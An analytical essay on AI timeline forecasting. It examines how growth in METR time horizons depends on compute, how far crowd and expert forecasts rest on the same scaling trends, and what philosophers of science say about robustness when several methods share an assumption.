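For the growth of A they use their economic model of ideas, in which A grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts grow at the same rate as the total, and the formula reduces to

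growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the last term is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, horizons grow half as fast.

We can see what this means in practice by using their values for γ and λ/β, the latter being 0.95. Growth rates here are measured in doublings, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithms | Yearly growth in horizon | Horizon doubles every |
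|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.7x | 3.4x | 6.8 months |
| 2x | 1.9x | 1.8x | 13.6 months |
| none | none | none | never |

The top row is close to METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. The bottom row shows a much larger slowdown than a compute-anchor calculation in which algorithms keep improving after compute stops growing.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way, so the models within it differ in compute but little in algorithms. If the power law is right, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line within each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

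The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. One common slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The curve levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the biggest had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but 30 points overstates the evidence, because the same models appear once for each benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured Llama on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the result decisive. Their framework also implies algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, close to an earlier Epoch estimate, but the interval runs from about 2x to 37x, so the match is weak evidence.

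Some levelling remained after the adjustment. A slightly bending curve fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, a slowdown in compute growth would hold back time horizons more, because each further gain in horizon takes more compute than the one before.

### The projection

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate and that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 pace after 2030. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

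With the slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone is delayed by seven years. The one-week milestone at 50% is delayed by only two years, or by seven with the bending curve. Harder milestones are delayed more because they fall mostly in the slow period, while developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown or soon after it starts.

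The spending plans are now more than a year old, and the simple trend also looks dated. Starting from o3's 110-minute time horizon, a 207-day doubling time would have led to a 12-hour horizon in late October 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, more than eight months early, although the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would match the trend. Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario primarily illustrative, and its dates should be read that way.

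### How well does the argument hold?

Two series that both rise for six years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown 1.6x a year, so a plot of horizon against headcount would also be fairly straight. The Llama and Qwen test partly addresses this problem because only the amount of training changes within each family, but it covers only the direct effect of training compute. No comparable test exists for the claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, and the value of 0.95 comes from an earlier estimate that Whitfill made with Anson Ho of Epoch AI. With that value, nearly half of all horizon growth depends on this untested effect.

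The other difficulty is that the growth rate of horizons no longer looks constant. A doubling time of 131 days means that horizons grow 6.9x a year. For the formula to produce this, compute would have to grow about 9x a year, or about 25x for the 89-day doubling time. Epoch estimates that training compute grows at a steady 5x a year. Total research compute may have grown faster than the compute used for the largest training runs, but it is unlikely to have grown that much faster.

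Kwa and colleagues suggested that the recent fast growth may come from reinforcement learning, which developers have used since 2024 to train models to take many steps towards a goal by rewarding them for results. The ECI frontier also changed pace in 2024. The gain from this training may happen only once. If so, progress will slow to the rate that compute growth supports, and extending the 89-day trend will give dates that are too early. If the gain continues, something other than compute growth is driving the trend.

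Part of the acceleration may also come from the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2024, so a trend that starts that year includes all of it. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later.

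Larger training efforts have not always brought sudden gains. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that heavily scaled-up reinforcement learning could bring 8-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so progress sped up without a large jump.

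Finally, the model leaves out progress driven by AI research labour. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. METR's recent study of Anthropic is evidence that labour can matter more than this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed about 80% of it, with great uncertainty, to the use of AI. The 95% interval for the speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index is 1.5 to 2.8 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change of pace is clear only when unreleased models are included.

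The claim that horizon growth is always proportional to compute growth therefore looks wrong for the past two or three years. A weaker version still holds, since more training compute does lengthen horizons when algorithms stay the same, and all the horizon growth observed so far has happened while compute was growing fast.

### From 16 hours to a work month

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as their target, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about a month, and an AI that could work through a month-long task might learn the context of a job in the same way. A work month is 167 hours, so reaching it from 16 hours requires 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months at four months per doubling, which is close to METR's figure since 2023, and 27 months at eight months per doubling.

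The last column below shows what happens if horizons double every four months for one more year and compute growth then halves, so that each doubling takes eight months.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Four-month doubling | Eight-month doubling | Slowdown after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 27 months | 15 months |
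| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |

If compute growth slows one year from the start, models reach a work-week horizon no later, a work-month horizon one to two months later, and a work-year horizon 16 months later. So for the next year or so, a break in compute growth would hardly affect the evidence from the horizon trend. Over several years, the trend is exposed to most of the same risk as a compute model. This also changes how to read the projection of a four-year delay. If the best models stood at 16 hours in May 2026 and their horizon kept doubling every four months, they would pass a work month in the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's planned growth slows at all.

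The starting point of 16 hours is uncertain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by then few were left. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest problems, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The lengths assigned to those tasks have a smaller effect. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at 8 hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%.

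Extrapolations beyond this point rest on older data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work year. It follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, so its target is at least 125 times longer than any horizon in the fit. The paper presents the resulting dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products.

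Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher to allow for faster recent growth. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached half her forecast, and in March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

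### What a software horizon says about automation

Even if compute growth and the horizon trend both continued, forecasts would still depend on the horizon chosen as the endpoint. METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly software work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

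METR timed people who were new to each task, so its horizons are longer than they would be if it had timed people who knew the work. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own software issues. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to about one to three hours for an experienced maintainer.

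Company data show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is far below 16 hours, but the horizon doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

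Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He looks at tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and the same rough calculation supports him there, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. This estimate fits a curve to only two success rates per month, which is very little data, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks measured. Still, a forecaster who needs AI to be reliable, for instance to leave a research project unattended, could find a much slower trend than one who counts occasional successes.

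Others reject the extrapolation altogether. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the unrealistic tasks and the small, biased sample of human testers, and concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, since success rates on real work at OpenAI are also rising. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) argues more carefully that METR's study was widely misread as a prediction of AGI within five years, when it provided little information about AGI.

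METR's newer measurements point to tasks where the software trend may not predict AI performance. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money on an open-ended research problem, speeding up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. Two older models made no real progress, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

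Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, but a program can't check the choice of a research direction. If developers use much of their additional compute for this training, compute growth could keep METR's time horizons on trend while research judgement improves more slowly. A forecaster who watched only compute and horizons would then have no sign that research would be automated later than expected.

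## Do crowd forecasts and expert surveys rest on the same trends?

A crowd forecast gives a date without a calculation, so readers have to infer its assumptions from other evidence. Some forecasters write down their reasons, and some also forecast inputs to the compute models, such as spending on the largest training run. Their dates also change over the years, and those changes can be compared with trends in compute and capability.

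### The reasons forecasters gave in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other large risks. Participants worked in teams, debated in writing, and summarised the arguments behind each team's forecasts. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are dated, but few other forecasting groups have recorded their reasoning in such detail.

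One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to hold up for two hours against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn a particular Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, as Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

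The teams cited scaling in arguments for both earlier and later dates. For earlier dates, forecasters wrote that the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, had gained support. For later dates, they wrote that current methods might need a breakthrough that more compute could not replace, that training data might run out, and that the last few per cent of the problem might take most of the work. One team pointed out that some members had projected compute from its past doubling time, which assumed that spending would keep rising as fast, and called such growth increasingly unsustainable.

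Teams also borrowed from the other methods. One argued for deferring to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, because they had thought about the question for longer. Another argument used Karnofsky's probabilities, which drew on expert surveys and Cotra's compute model. A forecaster who moved towards his figures was therefore relying indirectly on Cotra's model, so treating that forecaster's date as separate confirmation of Cotra's would count some of the same evidence twice.

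The tournament itself also brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 any time soon, so the organisers scored long-range answers partly on how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. Over the four months, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the four tests shrank by 38%. The AI experts' spread grew by 35%, but there were only nine of them. Around 33 superforecasters answered the question, but after months of discussion their answers amounted to fewer than 33 independent opinions.

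In an early review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI concluded that most judgement-based forecasts probably relied on recent progress in machine learning and on trends in research inputs. Epoch had little direct evidence for this and inferred it mainly from the dates. The judgement-based forecasts, with a combined median of 2045, were closer to Cotra's model than to models based on historical base rates. But similar dates can come from different reasoning, and Epoch acknowledged that it could not tell whether forecasters rejected the other models or accepted them with different inputs.

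The Samotsvety group gives clearer evidence because its forecasters explained why their timelines changed. The eight forecasters, chosen for strong results in forecasting contests, shortened their timelines considerably between September 2022 and early 2023. Epoch reports that a large factor was a shift from base-rate models towards models that follow progress in AI and its inputs.

### What the 2022 forecasters expected of compute

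XPT participants also forecast the price of compute, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. These are close to three of the inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left its compute requirement unchanged.

The table converts her doubling and halving times into yearly growth. The last column gives the growth that Epoch has since measured.

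| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.09x | 1.32x | 3.5x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.18x | 1.32x | 1.49x |
| Compute in the largest run (the two combined) | 1.29x | 1.74x | 5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54x | 1.2x to 1.4x | 3.0x |

The columns cover different periods. The superforecasters' first three figures are averages for 2024 to 2050. Their algorithmic figure runs only to 2030 and concerns image recognition. Epoch's figures cover the recent past. A long-run average should be lower than the rate over a few fast years, but the gap is still very large. Growth of 1.29x a year multiplies the compute of the largest run by about 700 between 2024 and 2050, an increase that takes about four years at 5x a year.

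The superforecasters expected the compute trend to break almost at once. Their teams argued that the cost of the largest runs seemed stuck at about $10 million, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that new research suggested very large models would run short of training text. One team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over." The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but by Epoch's estimate a run in 2023 had already cost more. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was too high, although by 2022 she considered that less likely.

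With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% with her own inputs. Hadshar puts the median from the superforecasters' inputs at about 2090 in one write-up and about 2080 in the other, and names spending growth as the largest cause of the difference from Cotra's result. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the tournament's 90% ranges for spending growth and algorithmic progress did not overlap Epoch's default 80% ranges for the Direct Approach.

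Hadshar later discounted the tournament's spending forecasts in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* because the figures for 2024 and 2030 looked so wrong. The 2060 median could still be right, since a forecaster can misjudge spending without misjudging when AGI will arrive. But the superforecasters and the compute modellers disagreed about the same quantity, and the compute the superforecasters expected would have pushed a compute model's AGI date back by decades.

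In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labour by 2070, while Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by then. If the superforecasters had accepted the model, most of this gap would reflect their doubt that having enough compute is sufficient to produce transformative AI. But Hadshar thinks they probably didn't accept it, and the survey's definition may also have been more demanding than Cotra's.

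About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed with the nearly identical claim that it would arise within fifty years. When answers depend this much on wording, it is risky to infer people's assumptions from the numbers alone.

### What the expert panel expected in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, LEAP, is newer and larger. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of participants' reasons for their forecasts. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median therefore combines differing views, and few panellists may hold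 the combination of beliefs that would produce it.

Panellists who gave similar numbers often had opposite reasons. The panel answered questions about AI companies and data centres in November and December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, some panellists described the high valuations and fast construction of data centres as a bubble in their written reasons, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without more staff. A collapse in investment would surprise the first group least, although both groups contributed to the same median.

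The median expert in the same survey expected the worldwide capacity of large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. This is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so some experts may have started from that projection. Data centre capacity does not translate directly into AI compute, because these buildings also run ordinary software, AI can take a growing share of them, and newer chips do more calculation per watt. Even so, the experts do not seem to have been extrapolating a trend of 5x a year.

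The panel has mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. That was only five of fifteen problems, so the percentage makes the jump look larger than it was, but the model still reached the score forecast for 2030 five years early. The Institute had earlier found that both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

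The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon come closest to a direct test of whether experts extrapolate trends. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Extending the record at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months also gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, while the faster recent doubling time of about four months gives 6.4 hours. Experts may have reached 3.4 in some other way, but it is the forecast one would expect if they had extended the older trend and ignored the acceleration.

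For later years, both experts and superforecasters expected slower growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings. If the experts' median horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and reaches 8 some time in 2030, each doubling takes between two and a half and a little over three years, compared with seven months up to the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median implies 10 to 20 months per doubling.

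| Forecast | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| METR's long-run trend from 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 7 months |

The experts therefore followed the trend for eight months and then expected it to slow by a factor of four or more. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' rule, compute growth would have to fall to about a quarter of its recent rate or less. The panellists may have had other reasons to expect a slowdown, such as doubts about reliability on long tasks, and medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other. But if the panellists had simply extended the trend, they would have put the eight-hour milestone in 2027.

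Part of this forecast is already in doubt. While the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both medians for the end of the year.

### Researchers who doubt that scaling leads to AGI

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most of them would therefore not expect AGI from these approaches even if compute and benchmark scores kept rising.

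This survey result is the clearest evidence against the idea that every source of timelines depends on scaling, but the question had no date, so the answers don't show when respondents expect AGI. Also, a researcher who thinks current methods are insufficient may think that compute determines how fast the field progresses, because new methods come from experiments that need compute. Slower compute growth would then also delay the breakthrough these researchers are waiting for.

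The answer also depends on what a respondent counts as "current approaches". One researcher could count reasoning models as scaling, while another could count them as the sort of new idea that scaling needed. The 76% is therefore strong evidence that AI researchers don't expect bigger versions of the same systems to be enough, but weaker evidence that their forecast dates would hold if compute growth slowed.

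### How the dates have moved

If crowds followed the trends mechanically, their forecast dates would stay the same when a trend ran as expected and move earlier when it ran faster.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys published AI researchers for their forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Training compute had been growing quickly throughout, with no change comparable to that shift. The obvious new information was ChatGPT and the models that followed it, which showed researchers what systems trained with that compute could do. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they expected it by 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI could perhaps already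 do it. The researchers seem to react to what systems can visibly do, so a long stall in visible progress would probably move their dates later.

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a general AI system fell from 50 years away in 2020 to a low in early 2025, then rose. In February 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both about two years later than a year earlier. Over the same twelve months, the length of task that the best model could complete half the time, as measured by METR, rose from one hour to about twelve. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 from about 1,900 forecasters, which reversed only a little of the two-year delay.

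The Metaculus median date for AGI moved later partly because time passed. A forecaster who always expects AGI in six years gives a date one year later every year. But the wait implied by the median also grew, from about six years in early 2025 to about seven a year later. Forecasters who read dates off METR's chart would not have expected a longer wait, so the Metaculus crowd was not using that method.

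The question's definition is a likely reason for the later median. One of its four conditions requires general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours points out that robotics lags behind, so a system could do most remote work and still not count, while another could meet all four conditions and be unable to do most remote jobs. If robotics is delaying the date, fast progress on software tasks hardly affects it. The crowd may also have overreacted to the excitement of early 2025 and then corrected itself, or different people may have answered. Under any of these explanations, forecasters could still expect compute to keep growing, so the later median doesn't show that they rely on something else.

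The median forecast hardly moved on an older Metaculus question with a lower bar, on "weakly general" AI. It was 2028 when the XPT closed in October 2022 and August 2028 in July 2026. Over the same period, the median for the harder question moved from 2040 to 2032. The steady date on the easier question is consistent with progress following the trend that forecasters expected. It could also mean that one remaining condition is an unfashionable test that no developer bothers to pass. An XPT team anticipated this problem with its own question, noting that probably nobody would build a system to meet exactly those four conditions.

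In the months when Metaculus users were moving their AGI forecasts later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel came to expect more of AI. The institute asked the panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, though 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

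### What the medians refer to

| Forecast | When asked | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | four tests, including robotic ability | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | October 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | most panellists agree that an affordable system beats the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
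| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | four tests, without robots | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | October 2023 | machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, but the median dates are 69 years apart. The gap between Metaculus and LEAP is 18 years, so wording can move a median by more than the usually cited disagreement between forecasting groups. The tasks median is also three years old, and the researchers' earlier estimates became out of date within a year.

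LEAP's median date of 2050 needs correcting before it is compared with the others, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the chance of AGI was 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If these medians are treated as one person's answers, the overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. The question also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.

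### Do the later medians already include a slowdown?

At the growth rates Epoch has measured, the remaining gap in Cotra's model would close in about six years. Suppose a panellist gave AGI by 2039 a 90% chance if scaling continues, but only a 20% chance overall. That panellist could give continued scaling at most about a 22% chance, since 0.22 × 0.9 is about 0.20. The median expert on the panel can't consistently believe both that scaling will probably continue and that, if it does, it will probably lead to AGI by 2039.

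The panel's late date has two possible explanations, and they matter for whether the panel shares the compute models' main risk. Some panellists may expect compute growth or its returns to slow. Their date already assumes a slowdown, so they would have little to revise if one came, and their date would be too late if growth continued. Their forecasts of data-centre capacity and of the eight-hour horizon fit this reading. Others may expect the trends to continue but, like most of the AAAI respondents, think they do not lead to AGI. They would have no reason to change their dates if compute growth slowed, unless they also thought that new ideas depend on experiments that need compute.

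A median can't separate these groups, because both push it later. A survey could separate them by asking for the date twice, once assuming training compute grows 5x a year until 2035 and once assuming that growth stops. The difference would directly measure how much a forecast depends on compute. An earlier median, like the one on Metaculus, leaves less room for any slowdown. If half the probability falls before late 2032, most of that half must come from futures in which the recent pace roughly holds, so a break in the next few years would delay the Metaculus date much more than the panel's.

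## How much is agreement worth when methods share an assumption?

Scientists often build several simplified models of the same thing and gain confidence when the models give the same result. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis and have argued about it for decades, because the models are rarely as independent as they look. AI timelines have the same problem. A compute model, a benchmark trend and a panel of forecasters may give similar dates while all relying on the same growth in compute.

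### The argument from robustness

The best-known early version of the argument is in the biologist Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins estimated that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't easily tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from one of the simplifications. He proposed using several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. A result that appears in all of them, which Levins called "the intersection of independent lies", depends relatively little on the details of any one.

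One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two kinds of environment and a fixed rule for how an organism's success declines as conditions move away from its best ones, and again from a model with a continuous range of environments and no fixed rule. Both models identify the best-adapted population and ignore genetics, so he claimed only that real populations would differ in the direction of that optimum. Because even this was not obvious, he built another model with a single gene in two variants, and the result held there too.

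Levins also gave an example of agreement that meant little. In two different models, populations with a higher natural growth rate end up smaller on average. He rejected the result because both models unintentionally made overcrowded populations crash faster when their growth rate was high. Adding some deaths from outside predators could reverse the conclusion. He found the problem by asking why the two models agreed, and counting how many models agreed would not have revealed it.

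In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt put the argument into probabilities. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all n mislead us is pⁿ. For three methods with p at 20%, that is 0.8%. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Jonah Schupbach compares this to the difference between a chain of reasoning, which is no stronger than its weakest link, and a web of independent reasons, which is no weaker than its strongest member. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the methods fail independently, which is in dispute.

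### Orzack and Sober's objection

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober challenged Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). As Levins later summarised their logical argument, if we know that one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. Models in science are nearly always in one of these last two situations.

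They also objected that Levins's models cannot be independent, because he required them to share a biological assumption. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

In his reply, Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, wrote that a model is usually partly true and partly false, so sorting whole models into true and false misses the point. He divided each model into a common core C and a variable part V, which differs from model to model. If C together with V₁ implies the result R, and so does C with V₂, C with V₃ and so on, then

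C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R

If the variable parts cover every reasonable possibility, the core C alone implies the result R. Agreement therefore shows that R follows from C and not from some convenient simplification. To believe R, we also need confidence that C is true, as Levins said explicitly. That confidence has to come from observation, both when scientists choose C and when they test its predictions.

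For AI timelines, the shared assumption is that compute and capability per unit of compute will keep growing at about their recent rates. The methods differ in how they get from that growth to a milestone. If several methods give early dates, we have learned that continued scaling implies an early date under several ways of reasoning, but not that scaling will continue. We can check the assumption before the milestone arrives by measuring compute and capability each year.

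Philosophers still disagree about how far Levins's reply succeeds. In a handbook chapter, Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen describe one camp that accepts robustness arguments under strict conditions and another that regards any apparent robustness of a model's result as illusory evidence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* takes a position between them. It argues that to be highly confident in a robust result, a scientist would have to show that the result doesn't depend on any false assumption in the family of models. Changing one assumption is not enough, but each successful change brings the family closer to that standard. Changing the milestone in a timeline model but keeping its compute projection would leave an important assumption untested.

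### What "independent" has to mean

Methods can be independent even if one's result has a bearing on another's, since accurate methods tend to agree just by being accurate. Schupbach illustrates this with Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Anyone who had seen dust particles jitter in water would expect them to jitter in ethanol, yet repeating the experiment in ethanol was still worthwhile.

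Wimsatt's version requires only that the methods fail for unrelated reasons. This is better, but Schupbach points out that respected scientific cases don't meet it. Brown suspended both pollen and minerals in water, so if the water had caused the motion, both experiments would have misled him.

Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their ratios. This works if the two are independent given that the hypothesis is true, and also independent given that it is false. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) call this condition conditional probabilistic independence.

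Applied to timelines, the condition is that, given whether the milestone arrives by a certain date, an error by one method doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Two methods that both project compute forward will usually fail this test. If the milestone turns out to be late and one method had predicted an early date, a likely reason is that compute growth slowed, which would have misled the other method too.

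Using different data and instruments doesn't guarantee independence in this sense. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half the suspects are from La Jolla and half are from elsewhere. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%, even though the blood test and the hair analysis use different data and instruments.

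They also describe cases where different tests rely on one shared step, which they call an inferential bottleneck. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported six kinds of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. All six used material purified in the same way, and critics argued that traces of protein in it could be carrying the traits instead. The tests could not detect protein below about 5%. Later work showed that Avery was right, so a conclusion can be true despite a bottleneck. But until someone checks the shared step, several results that depend on it are worth little more than one.

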